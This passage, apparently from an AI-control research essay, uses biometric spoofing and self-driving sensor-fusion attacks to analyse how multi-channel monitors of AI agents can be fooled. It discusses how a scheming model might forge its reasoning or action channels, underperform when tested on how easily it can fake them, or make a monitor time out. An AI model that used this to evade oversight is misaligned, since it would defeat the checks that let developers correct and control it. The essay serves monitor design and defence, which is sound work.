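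*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but the improvements didn't lead to more interviews. They were mainly in standardised passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued high-quality letters written by people more. The study concludes that the models made letters less informative overall. The two studies differ on whether the applicants benefited, but in both the tool brought weak letters closer to strong ones.

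Making writing easier doesn't necessarily have this effect. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that generative AI can make signals harder to tell apart under some conditions and reveal skill more clearly under others. For example, if able applicants got more out of the tool than weak ones, their letters would stand out even more. Making a signal easier to produce is harmful when it mostly helps the people the signal is supposed to screen out.

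A new tool or ability that makes forging easier could greatly weaken a monitor. In the earlier example, a fifth of guilty parties found forging worth an effort of 8, which limited the likelihood ratio of a clean signal to 5. If the effort fell to 1, nine-tenths of them would forge, and the limit would drop to about 1.1.

Where faking has a market price, a scorer can at least watch for such changes. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating some costs from prices, so that if calls became cheaper, the scorer could recalculate how much people would fake them without repeating the experiment. A sudden new ability to fake a signal has no market price, so the scorer would have to measure again.

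### Offering incentives to an AI model

A developer could run a similar experiment on an AI model by rewarding it for a cleaner reading on one channel, varying the reward at random, and measuring how far the reading moves. In some ways this would be easier than in Kenya, because the developer could run the same task thousands of times with and without the reward and get much more precise estimates than one week of a person's phone use allows.

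The model would have to be doing something the monitor is meant to catch, such as a forbidden side task in a test environment. A model that is doing nothing wrong can produce clean reasoning without effort, so the developer would learn little from it about how hard faking is for a model with something to hide. The developer would also need to measure how much worse the model does at the side task while keeping signs of it out of the monitored channel, since that loss may be the main disadvantage of faking for a scheming model.

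The size of the incentive matters too. The Kenyan payments went up to about $10 a week, and the roughly proportional response within that range doesn't show what people would do for $10,000. A scheming model that expects an alarm to end its plans may have much more at stake than any reward in a test. It might also respond differently to a reward from its developers than to its own aims.

People who held back in Kenya lost money, whereas a scheming model could gain by appearing unable to fake a channel its developers were about to rely on. A weak response therefore wouldn't prove that the channel is hard to fake, although a strong one would prove that it is easy. The developer should treat the measured difficulty as an upper limit on the true difficulty, and measure it again for every new model and after any training that rewards clean readings.

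## Spoofing one trait in combined biometric systems

Biometric systems check who someone is from physical traits such as a face, a fingerprint or an iris. Many combine scores from several traits, so an impostor can attack them much as a guilty party can attack a monitor with several channels. Researchers have made physical fakes, presented them to sensors and measured their scores.

### From match scores to a decision

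When someone enrols, the system stores a template of each trait. Later, a person claims that identity and presents a face and a finger. A separate matcher compares each trait with its template and gives a match score. A fusion rule then combines the scores, and the system accepts anyone whose combined score reaches the threshold. Here, a high score counts in the person's favour. A false acceptance lets an impostor in, like a missed alarm in a monitor, and a false rejection turns a genuine user away, like a false alarm.

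Here is an example in which the system adds two scores and accepts a total of 1.0 or more:

| Person at the sensor | Face | Fingerprint | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | Accept |
| Genuine user in poor light | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Accept |
| Ordinary impostor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Reject |
| Impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Accept |
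| Impostor with a poor fake fingerprint | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Reject |

The impostor with the perfect fake fingerprint gets exactly the same scores as the genuine user photographed in poor light, so any threshold that stops one also stops the other. Designers combine traits partly so that a good fingerprint can make up for a bad photograph, and the impostor exploits this.

Designers believed that an impostor would have to fake every trait to fool a combined system. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, found no theory or experiment to support this belief. It rested on intuition and, mainly, on the greater accuracy of combined systems.

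### Experiments with perfect fakes

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, studied what happens when an impostor successfully spoofs one trait. They proposed two fusion rules that account for how secure each trait is, and found them more robust than traditional rules.

Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) give figures for this approach in a related conference paper, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*. They created virtual users by pairing faces from one database with fingerprints from another. They fitted the rules on 40 users, tested them on 60, and repeated this with ten random pairings. They simulated a perfect fake face, without making any fakes, by combining a genuine image of the victim's face with the impostor's own fingerprint.

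Each threshold let in 0.1 percent of impostors who weren't spoofing. Of impostors with a perfect fake face, 43 percent got past the ordinary likelihood ratio rule. The fake face affected this rule the most, although it and a weighted sum had been the most accurate rules without spoofing.

*Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) found that false acceptances rose dramatically when an impostor spoofed either the face or the fingerprint. The paper also points out that each additional trait gives an intruder another place to attack. According to Akhtar, experiments on systems that combined face, fingerprint and iris also showed that one fake trait could be enough to fool the system. As a simple precaution, he describes setting the threshold where the share of spoofers accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. This stops more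 spoofers than a threshold based on ordinary impostors, but it also rejects more genuine users.

### Putting spoofing into the likelihood ratio

The ordinary rule compares how probable the scores are for a genuine user and for an impostor who presents their own face and finger. Ling and colleagues changed the impostor side of the comparison to include impostors who spoof. They assumed that 1 percent of impostors spoof, and that equal shares of these fake the face, the fingerprint or both. They set each trait's security level, the probability that a fake fails, at 0.3 for faces and 0.7 for fingerprints. A successful fake scores exactly like the genuine trait.

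Under these assumptions, an impostor can have a genuine-looking face and an ordinary impostor's fingerprint in two ways. The impostor may fake only the face and succeed, or fake both and succeed only with the face. The total probability is

(0.01/3) × 0.7 + (0.01/3) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.00397

The same reasoning gives 0.0013 for a fingerprint alone and 0.0007 for both traits. The remaining 0.994 covers impostors whose scores all look like an impostor's. If L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary likelihood ratios in favour of a genuine user from the face and the fingerprint, the new ratio is

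L₁L₂ / (0.994 + 0.00397L₁ + 0.0013L₂ + 0.0007L₁L₂)

Here are three people whom the ordinary rule treats alike:

| Face ratio (L₁) | Fingerprint ratio (L₂) | Ordinary combined ratio | Spoof-aware ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.5 |

Two moderately good matches keep nearly all their value, but an excellent match alongside a bad one loses most of it because a spoofer would produce that pattern. The loss is greater when the excellent match is the face, which is modeled as easier to fake. This is an early example of weighting evidence by how hard it is to forge. The possibility of forgery also keeps the ratio from exceeding 1/0.0007, or about 1,430, even for two perfect matches, just as it limits the value of any exculpatory signal.

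In the test with the perfect fake face, the new rule accepted 4.3 percent of impostors, while the ordinary rule accepted 43 percent. The other new rule, which used fuzzy logic to turn verbal rules of thumb into a score, accepted 4.7 percent.

However, Ling and colleagues set the security levels by hand, from general knowledge and experience. In a later presentation, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju noted that people had mostly either judged this security subjectively, as low, medium or high, or tested it with spoofed samples. They proposed a measure that includes the time needed to make a spoof. The designer must also guess how many impostors will try spoofing, because this can't be learned from training data that contain no spoofers.

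### How real fakes score

These experiments and the new likelihood ratio all assumed that a successful fake scores like the real trait. This assumption saves researchers from making fakes, but it may be wrong. *Robustness of multi-modal biometric verification systems under realistic spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2011) tested it. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that an actual fake of one trait can fool a combined system, but found that assuming perfect fakes can be too pessimistic.

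Akhtar's thesis gives detailed results. The researchers made fake fingerprints from silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, using moulds that the owners helped to make. For fake faces, they showed the camera a photograph on a laptop screen, a printed photograph, or a personal photograph of the kind an attacker might find online. They tested five fusion rules and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The table shows how many spoofers got past the ordinary likelihood ratio rule when its threshold let in 1 percent of ordinary impostors:

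| What the impostor fakes | Latex fingerprints and photos on a screen | Silicone fingerprints and personal photos |
|---|---|---|
| Face, real fake | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Face, simulated perfect fake | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Fingerprint, real fake | 65% | 21% |
| Fingerprint, simulated perfect fake | 95% | 97% |
| Both, real fakes | 66% | 20% |

A fake fingerprint alone was often enough to fool the combined systems, and adding a fake face made almost no difference. Simulations that assumed perfect fake fingerprints greatly overestimated the danger, especially for silicone fakes. The combined systems were still harder to fool than a single matcher, even when the impostor faked both traits. These systems are more than a decade old, so the results are better evidence about fusion rules than about current products.

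Unlike the attacker in the earlier worked example, the impostor here gains most by faking the strong detector's signal, the fingerprint. The likelihood ratio rule gave the inaccurate face matcher so little influence that even a perfect fake face barely helped, though fake faces may be easier to make, as Akhtar notes. A strong detector therefore needs to be hard to spoof as well as accurate.

The fake doesn't have to be good, either. In *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues simulated fakes of different quality using scores from 517 people. One system let in 1 percent of ordinary impostors. It let in more than half of spoofers when the mean and spread of the fake fingerprint scores were just over 15 percent of the way from impostor scores to genuine ones. The fingerprint matcher separated genuine users from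 impostors so well that a score slightly above the usual impostor range was strong evidence of a genuine user.

A plain sum of the scores gave the fingerprint less influence. In Akhtar's test, it accepted only 28 percent of impostors who used latex fingerprints, but it also accepted 16 percent of those who used a photo on a screen. It rejected 17 percent of genuine users, compared with 5 percent under the likelihood ratio rule.

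### When the model of forging is wrong

The spoof-aware likelihood ratio did poorly in these tests. Akhtar used the same settings as the 2009 work, but left out its scores for the quality of each sample. With the threshold that let in 1 percent of ordinary impostors, the new rule accepted 64.7 percent of latex fingerprints, and the ordinary one accepted 64.9 percent. A stricter threshold, which let in only 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors, gave these results for silicone fingerprints:

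| Rule | Real fakes accepted | Simulated perfect fakes accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 10.0% | 94% | 4.6% |
| Spoof-aware likelihood ratio | 9.6% | 85% | 8.3% |

The new rule gave some protection against the perfect fakes it was designed for, but hardly any against real ones, and it turned away nearly twice as many genuine users. The rejection rate varied a lot between runs, so the exact increase is uncertain.

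Akhtar concludes that the new rule performed significantly worse than standard ones and blames the assumption of perfect fakes. His figures support a narrower conclusion, that the clearest harm was the extra rejections at the strict threshold. The new rule accepted about as many actual fakes as the ordinary one. The assumption also can't fully explain the results, because at the looser threshold the rule failed to stop even perfect fakes.

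The assumed rate of spoofing may be part of the problem. Under the formula above, an impostor whose face has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 can still reach a combined ratio of about 73 with a perfect fingerprint. If the threshold is lower than that, the impostor gets in despite the correction. The settings also treated fingerprints as hard to fake, which reduced the correction for the trait that mattered most. The developer of a monitor could make the same mistake by assuming that the strongest channel is also the hardest to forge.

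Fumera, Marcialis and colleagues (2014), in *Multimodal Anti-spoofing in Biometric Recognition Systems*, observe that defences for combined systems consist mainly of fusion rules based on assumptions about how fakes score. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, tried to put those assumptions on a better footing by modelling a fake's score as

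fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α is 0 for a useless fake and 1 for a perfect one. It varies from one attempt to the next, even when the impostor uses the same kind of fake. The averages differed widely:

| Fake | Average α |
|---|---|
| Alginate fingerprints, and silicone ones from a 2009 competition | 0.08 |
| Gelatin fingerprints | 0.23 |
| Latex fingerprints, and silicone ones from a 2011 competition | 0.40 |
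| Personal photos and 3D masks | 0.38 |
| Printed photos of the face | 0.78 |
| Photos of the face on a screen | 0.91 |

The averages depended mainly on how the fake was made and hardly at all on the sensor, the matcher or the group of users. A designer can therefore measure a spoofing technique once and simulate its effect on other systems that use the same trait. But knowing the material isn't enough to predict the result, since silicone fakes appear at both ends of the fingerprint range.

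Biggio and colleagues then choose the fusion rule that minimises a weighted average of false acceptances, with one term for ordinary impostors and one for each kind of spoofing, while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. The weights depend on how common each attack will be, which the designer still has to guess. They also vary α beyond the values for known fakes to estimate the effect of new ones. They report that this method predicted the effect of fakes they had not used to build the model, and that the resulting rules can better balance accuracy and resistance to spoofing.

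A monitor's developer could similarly measure how forged reasoning or forged actions score under each known forging method, instead of assuming that every forgery is perfect.

### Checking traits in turn and looking for fakes

The systems above are parallel and collect every trait before deciding. A serial system checks one trait first and asks for another only if the result is unclear. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* compared the two designs under real attacks with fake faces and fingerprints. A single fake could beat either design, but the serial one could offer a good compromise between accuracy, speed and robustness. But if a serial system accepts a strong first match, an impostor who fakes the first trait well can get in without a second check.

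A system can also use liveness detection, which looks for signs that a sample is fake. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) combined liveness scores with match scores. Each of the study's 85 virtual users had four fingerprints and a face, and the researchers replaced one to five of these samples with fakes. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

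When the system summed the match scores, the equal error rate was zero without fakes, 2.3 percent with one fake and 12.2 percent with five. When it used the median score instead, the rate was 0.4 percent without fakes, 0.9 percent with one and 1.2 percent with two. Fakes affect the median less because one or two extreme scores out of five can't move it far.

The choice of trait mattered here too. Under the sum rule, the equal error rate was 7.3 percent with one fake face and only 1.2 percent with one fake fingerprint. Akhtar's tests showed the opposite pattern. An impostor with one fake fingerprint still had to pass the checks on three other fingers, and Wild and colleagues warn that their face images were of poor quality.

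Their own method plots each sample's match score and liveness score as a point. It finds the median point, discards points too far from it, averages the rest, and uses logistic regression to turn the average into a decision. Its equal error rate was 0.5 percent without fakes and stayed below 2 percent even when all five samples were fake. But the equal error rate is calculated with a threshold set separately for each attack, while a real system has to fix its threshold without knowing how many samples will be fake, so its errors could be higher.

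Combining match and liveness scores worked much better than rejecting anyone with a suspicious sample, which gave an equal error rate of about 22 percent. The liveness detectors were only about 85 percent accurate, and their mistakes add up over five samples. Even if each detector wrongly flagged only 5 percent of real samples and the errors were independent, 23 percent of genuine users would fail at least one check. Adding match scores to liveness scores also reduced the error in detecting fake fingerprints from 18.4 to 13.9 percent, because imperfect fakes tend to match less well than real traits.

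## Attacks on combined cameras, lidar and satellite positioning

Self-driving cars combine sensors, much as biometric systems combine traits, because each one fails in conditions another can handle. Researchers have attacked these combinations, and engineers have worked out how many sensors an attacker can corrupt before the correct values can no longer be recovered.

### What cars combine

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe how a car's usual sensors complement each other. Cameras are cheap and show fine detail, but do badly in low light. Lidar uses laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional map of points. Radar works in fog and rain, but at a lower resolution. A car typically finds its position by combining satellite positioning (GPS), lidar scans matched against a stored map, and motion sensors that measure acceleration and rotation.

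A designer can combine sensors at different stages:

- Fusing raw data means merging the measurements themselves, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image.
- Fusing learned features means that a separate neural network turns each sensor's data into a list of numbers, and further layers combine the lists.
- Fusing decisions means that each sensor has its own detector, and a rule matches up the objects they find.

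Decision-level rules are easier to debug, and engineers can swap detectors in and out. An AI monitor that adds up separate channel scores is closest to this design.

### How a false position can displace a true one

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied whether false satellite signals could mislead Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo estimated its position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings over time. The filter keeps a running estimate and a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. When a reading with variance R arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. If there is only one number to estimate, that fraction is

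P / (P + R)

The filter also guards against outliers. A common test treats a reading as an outlier if

(reading − estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84

These safeguards usually worked. Shen and colleagues searched for the strongest possible ten-second attacks on a recorded drive, and about three-quarters of them couldn't shift the estimate by the 90 centimetres needed to put a car off a local road. With simulated, noise-free sensors, none shifted it by more than 8 centimetres.

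But 14 percent of the attacks on the recorded drive shifted the estimate by more than 2 metres. In these cases the error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the genuine lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

For example, suppose the estimate and every new reading have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so P and R are both 0.04. The test then rejects any reading more than 55 centimetres from the estimate. If false satellite readings have already moved the estimate 70 centimetres from the truth, the filter rejects a perfectly accurate lidar reading. But it accepts a false satellite reading 30 centimetres further out, which moves the estimate another 15 centimetres from the truth.

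Lidar corrections normally stop the error from getting that large. The take-over effect was most strongly associated with periods when the filter's estimate or the lidar position was unusually uncertain. During these periods, the filter relied more on the satellite readings, which the attacker controlled.

Shen and colleagues designed an attack that exploits such periods and simulated it on six recorded drives. If the attack could last two minutes, the best settings for each drive pushed the estimate far enough to put the car off the road from at least 97 percent of starting points, and in the oncoming lane from at least 91 percent. With settings chosen on other drives, the average success rates were 84 and 81 percent respectively. Random false positions rarely worked against Apollo, which suggests the attack's timing mattered. Nobody tried the attack on a real car, and the researchers had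 to simulate the lidar positions for five of the drives. They assumed these positions were perfectly accurate, which should have made the attack harder.

The filter failed because it checked each sensor against an estimate that the attacker had already influenced. An AI monitor could fail in a similar way if it discounted any channel that disagreed with its running assessment of an agent. After a long stretch of forged reasoning, it might dismiss the first suspicious action as noise.

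Shen and colleagues suggest checking the position against something outside the filter, such as lane markings in camera images. This could reveal the attack, but the car would still lack a reliable position and might have to stop in a dangerous place.

### One object that fools camera and lidar

Cars that combine cameras and lidar rely on at least one sensor getting the right answer. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with a single physical object. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects laser pulses, so the researchers used optimisation to find slightly altered shapes that both detectors would miss.

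The researchers tested a traffic cone, a bench and a large toy car in 100 recorded road scenes each, against four pairs of detectors from Apollo and another open-source driving system. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, so no rule for combining their decisions could have detected it. Attacks with the cone and the bench succeeded in every scene, and those with the toy car succeeded in 91 to 97 percent. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 percent of scenes.

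Physical tests gave similar results. A lidar on a real car detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames, but a 3D-printed altered cube of the same size in only 1 of 108. In a miniature road scene, the camera and lidar both missed an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. In a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each cone, Apollo hit the altered cone every time and always stopped for the ordinary one.

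Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, though toy cars designed to fool one pair of detectors also fooled the other pairs about 75 percent of the time. They didn't test a complete self-driving car on a road, or systems that fuse learned features. The best defence they tried, smoothing the sensor data, reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent without making ordinary cones harder to detect. They didn't test this defence against an attacker who adapted to it.

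The altered cone fooled the camera and lidar at once, so having both gave the car little protection. A designer could easily count the two as independent because they fail for different reasons in ordinary driving. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or sensors at other angles, but point out that an object's shape affects radar too.

An AI monitor could have the same weakness if a single cause can affect several of its channels. For example, someone might convince a model that a harmful task is an authorised exercise. The model's reasoning, its answers about its own conduct and perhaps its internal activations could then all look innocent, even though the person never attacked those channels separately.

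### Training a network to cope with one bad source

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain why a network that learns to combine sources may depend too much on one of them. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three things: something only the camera shows (weight 1), something only the lidar shows (weight 1), and something both show (weight 4). The network can take the shared information from either source or both, as long as the two weights on it add up to 4. Every split is perfect on clean data, so ordinary training doesn't favor any particular one.

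The splits produce different errors once a source becomes noisy. If the network takes all the shared information from the lidar, noise with a variance of 1 in each lidar measurement produces an average squared error of 1² + 4² = 17, while the same noise in the camera produces an error of only 1. An even split gives an error of 1² + 2² = 5 whichever source is noisy, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. If the information that only the lidar shows had a weight of 3, the network should take more of the shared information from the camera. Giving the shared information a weight of 3 on the camera and 1 on the lidar would produce an error of 10 whichever source was noisy, while an even split would give 13 if the lidar were noisy.

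Kim and Ghosh turned this into a training method. It alternates between clean examples and examples in which it adds noise to each source in turn, then adjusts the network to reduce the larger error. They tested it on a system that finds cars in three dimensions from camera and lidar data. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding more cars with fewer false detections. "One noisy source" gives the lower of the scores with a noisy camera and with a noisy lidar:

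| Training | Easy cases, clean | Easy cases, one noisy source | Moderate cases, clean | Moderate cases, one noisy source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sources at once | 76.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise in one source at a time | 76.3 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

The method recovered most of the lost performance on easy cases with almost no drop in the clean score, but it lowered the clean score on moderate cases. But the noise was random, and an attacker can choose much more damaging changes.

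Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested changes to a single source on systems with three. Their defence adds a network that compares the sources' learned features and estimates the probability that each source is the odd one out, or that none is. The system combines the features in four ways, once with all three sources and once with each source left out, and uses the estimated probabilities to weight the four combinations.

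Here are the average precision scores for detecting cars from a camera image, lidar and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera views. The attacker changed one source slightly and knew everything about the system, including the defence:

| Method | No attack | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Depth map attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Average of three networks | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
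| Kim and Ghosh's method, adapted | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked source left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Two good sources couldn't outweigh one bad source in an ordinary system, even when the system simply averaged all three, because one extreme value can move an average a long way. The odd-one-out defence did almost as well as a system that was told which source to ignore.

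The defence depends on the sources sharing enough information. On the driving data, it identified the attacked source 94 to 98 percent of the time. On kitchen videos, which combined images, motion and sound, that fell to 73 to 89 percent, and it wrongly flagged a source in a third of the untouched clips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller overlap between those sources. The false flags did little harm because the system could still use the other sources. At that rate, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever its channels seemed inconsistent would produce far too many false alarms.

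The attacks were also digital and affected only one source at a time. Two of the three sources in the driving test come from cameras, so a physical object like Cao and colleagues' cone might change both and leave the lidar as the only source that disagrees.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that only a few examined attacks on sensor fusion itself. They list defences that check sensors against each other as a research gap. In their simulation, a coordinated attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals made a car detect objects that weren't there.

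### Guarantees from overlapping intervals

The defences above have been tested but come with no guarantee. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule that has one. Each of n sensors reports an interval, which always contains the true value if the sensor is working. The designer assumes that at most f sensors are faulty, so the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The rule finds the smallest and largest values that do so and returns the interval between them, which must therefore contain the true value.

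Suppose five sensors measure the distance to an obstacle that is 21.5 metres away. Sensor A reports 18–22 metres, B 19–23, C 20–24 and D 21–25. The table shows what happens when E, and then C and D as well, are faulty:

| Faulty reports | Faults the designer allows for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E reports 30–34 | 1 | 21–22 |
| E reports 30–34 | 2 | 20–23 |
| E reports 17–21 | 1 | 20–22 |
| C, D and E all report 30–34 | 2 | 30–34 |

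In the first row, only values from 21 to 22 lie in at least four intervals. This result is more precise than any single sensor's reading, and the system can identify E as faulty because its interval doesn't overlap the result. Allowing for a second fault makes the result less precise. In the third row, E's false report is close enough to the truth to escape detection, but it only widens the result by a metre.

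In the last row, three sensors are faulty, which is more than the designer assumed. They agree with each other, so the rule returns their false value and identifies A and B, the only working sensors, as faulty. Allowing for three faults would keep the true value inside the result, but an attacker with three of the five sensors could then make the result too wide to be useful.

In general, the result stays reasonably precise if fewer than half the sensors are faulty and the system can detect intervals that are too wide. If it can't, fewer than a third can be faulty. If every faulty sensor visibly stops working, one good sensor is enough. A system can therefore tolerate a channel that goes blank much more easily than one that gives a plausible false reading.

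### Recovering the state of a changing system

Marzullo's sensors all measure the same thing. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) considers sensors that measure different aspects of a system whose state changes according to known linear equations. The attacker can make the corrupted sensors show any values, but can't switch to different sensors during the attack.

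Suppose two possible states would produce different readings on only four sensors. An attacker who corrupts two of the four can make those two match the wrong state. The readings are then the same as if the wrong state were true and the attacker had corrupted the other two sensors, so no method can tell which state is real. A system can withstand q corrupted sensors only if every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observations.

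The number of corrupted sensors must be less than half the total, which means at most two out of five or four out of ten. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate this many corrupted sensors after enough readings.

Some systems fall well short of it, though. Suppose a vehicle moves at a constant speed and has two position sensors and three speedometers. If one position sensor is always 10 metres off, the speedometers can't show which one is wrong, because they would give the same readings at either position. The system has five sensors but can't withstand the corruption of even one position sensor. A third position sensor would solve this.

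The best method for working out the true state looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it guarantees the right answer only under stricter conditions. Their basic model also leaves out ordinary measurement noise.

### How far the guarantees apply to an AI monitor

Both guarantees need a limit on how many sensors an attacker can corrupt. A scheming model directly controls four of the five usual channels, all except the activation probe. It may be unable to forge all four, since making its actions look harmless could mean giving up its plan. But the model already has access to these channels, so the limit would have to come from how hard each one is to forge. If a single act can forge several channels, they should also count as one sensor.

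The limit on wrong channels has to include channels that are wrong by chance, as well as those an attacker has forged. Marzullo assumes that working sensors are never wrong, but the reasoning channel in the earlier example missed a fifth of guilty sessions even when nobody was forging it. If a monitor can tolerate two wrong channels out of five and one is wrong by chance, the attacker only has to forge two more to defeat it.

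A monitor's channels also measure different things. If an agent's reasoning looks suspicious but its actions look harmless, someone may have forged the actions, or the agent may be planning something it hasn't done yet. In the second case, the action log is like the speedometers, because it looks the same whether or not the agent has a harmful plan. Fawzi and colleagues could combine different kinds of sensor because they had equations for how the system would change, but nobody has comparable equations for how a model's reasoning leads to its actions.

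The guarantees apply best when several channels record the same fact. For example, a command log, a backup system and the agent's report may all show whether the agent deleted a file. If an attacker can falsify only one of these and the others are accurate, the majority will be right. But evidence of why the agent deleted the file may appear only in its reasoning and its activations. With two channels, one successful forgery leaves the monitor with a tie.

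## Rules for combining signals and what each costs to beat

Designers often add detectors hoping that an attacker will have to fool all of them. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) used mathematical models and a spam filter to examine why and how combining classifiers can make evasion harder. The fusion rule determines how many channels the attacker has to forge and whether the easiest ones to forge are enough.

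### Any flag, every flag or a vote

In the earlier four-channel example, lowering a reading by one point costs 1 on channel A, 2 on B, 10 on C and 50 on the strong detector. Now suppose each channel has its own threshold and either flags a session or doesn't. A guilty party exceeds all four thresholds by one point, so avoiding the four flags costs 1, 2, 10 and 50 respectively.

If any single flag raises the alarm, the attacker has to silence all four channels, at a total cost of 63. If the alarm needs all four flags, silencing channel A is enough, at a cost of 1. In general, if the alarm needs k flags out of n, the attacker silences the n − k + 1 cheapest channels.

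| Flags needed for an alarm | Cost to beat if all four flag | Cost to beat if only the strong detector flags | Total false-positive rate at 1% per channel | Rate per channel that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63 | 50 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Two | 13 | 0 | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 0.0004% | 14% |
| Four | 1 | 0 | 0.000001% | 32% |

The last two columns assume that the channels' false alarms are independent. An innocent session passes all four channels with probability 0.99⁴, or 0.961, so 3.9 percent of innocent sessions set off an alarm if one flag is enough. At a million sessions a day, that means about 39,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The combined rate is lower if the channels tend to wrongly flag the same sessions, and it can never exceed the sum of the separate rates.

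Holding each channel to a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent weakens the strong detector. Suppose its readings have a standard deviation of 1 and average 3 points higher for guilty parties than for innocent ones. It catches 75 percent of guilty parties at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only 58 percent at 0.25 percent. The developer can instead divide the false alarms unequally. Allowing the strong detector 0.7 percent and the other channels 0.1 percent each still keeps the total at about 1 percent, and the strong detector catches 71 percent of guilty parties.

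Voting rules can use lower thresholds, so an attacker has to lower a guilty reading further to avoid a flag. Suppose innocent readings on every channel are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a guilty party reads 3.8 points above the innocent average on every channel. With total false alarms held at 1 percent, beating the four rules takes about 63, 27, 8 and 3 units of effort, respectively. The any-flag rule is still the hardest to beat, but by a smaller margin than before.

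The median works like a majority vote, since the median of five readings is above a threshold exactly when at least three of the readings are. This makes sense when several channels record the same fact, as in the biometric system that took five samples from one person. But if only the strong detector can detect a scheming model's plan, the other channels will outvote it even if no readings are forged.

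*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes software that attaches several monitors to an AI agent and combines their verdicts. Its policies for combining them include unanimous, priority and deny-overrides, in which a single refusal blocks the action. The developer also has to decide what happens when a monitor returns no verdict in time. If the system lets the action go ahead, an attacker who can make a monitor time out doesn't need to fool it. Blocking the action prevents this, but then a broken monitor stops harmless work.

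### When a cheap check goes first

Running an expensive check on every session may cost too much, so developers often use a cheap one to choose which sessions get it. Suppose the cheap check forwards 95 percent of guilty sessions and 5 percent of innocent ones, and the expensive check flags 90 percent of the guilty sessions it receives and 2 percent of the innocent ones. Together they catch about 86 percent of guilty sessions with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and the expensive check runs on only about 5 percent of sessions.

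If the alarm goes off only when both checks flag something, an attacker can fool whichever check is easier. This will often be the one that is cheaper to run, and the alarm then stays silent however good the other check is.

A partial remedy is to send a random tenth of the cleared sessions to the second check. An attacker who can fool only the first check then has a 9 percent chance of setting off the alarm on each attempt, and a 61 percent chance of setting it off at least once in ten. The second check would run on about 15 percent of the traffic, and the false-positive rate would rise to about 0.3 percent. A spammer could tolerate that risk of detection, but it might deter a scheming model that must avoid even one alarm.

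### Scores that cannot fall

The attack on the weighted sum cost only 2.5 because the weak channels, A and B, could subtract from the total. Suppose the monitor instead counts a weak channel only when its reading is above zero. With a threshold of 3 and the strong detector at +5, forging the weak channels can't bring the total below 5. The attacker has to lower the strong detector's reading by 2 points, which costs 100.

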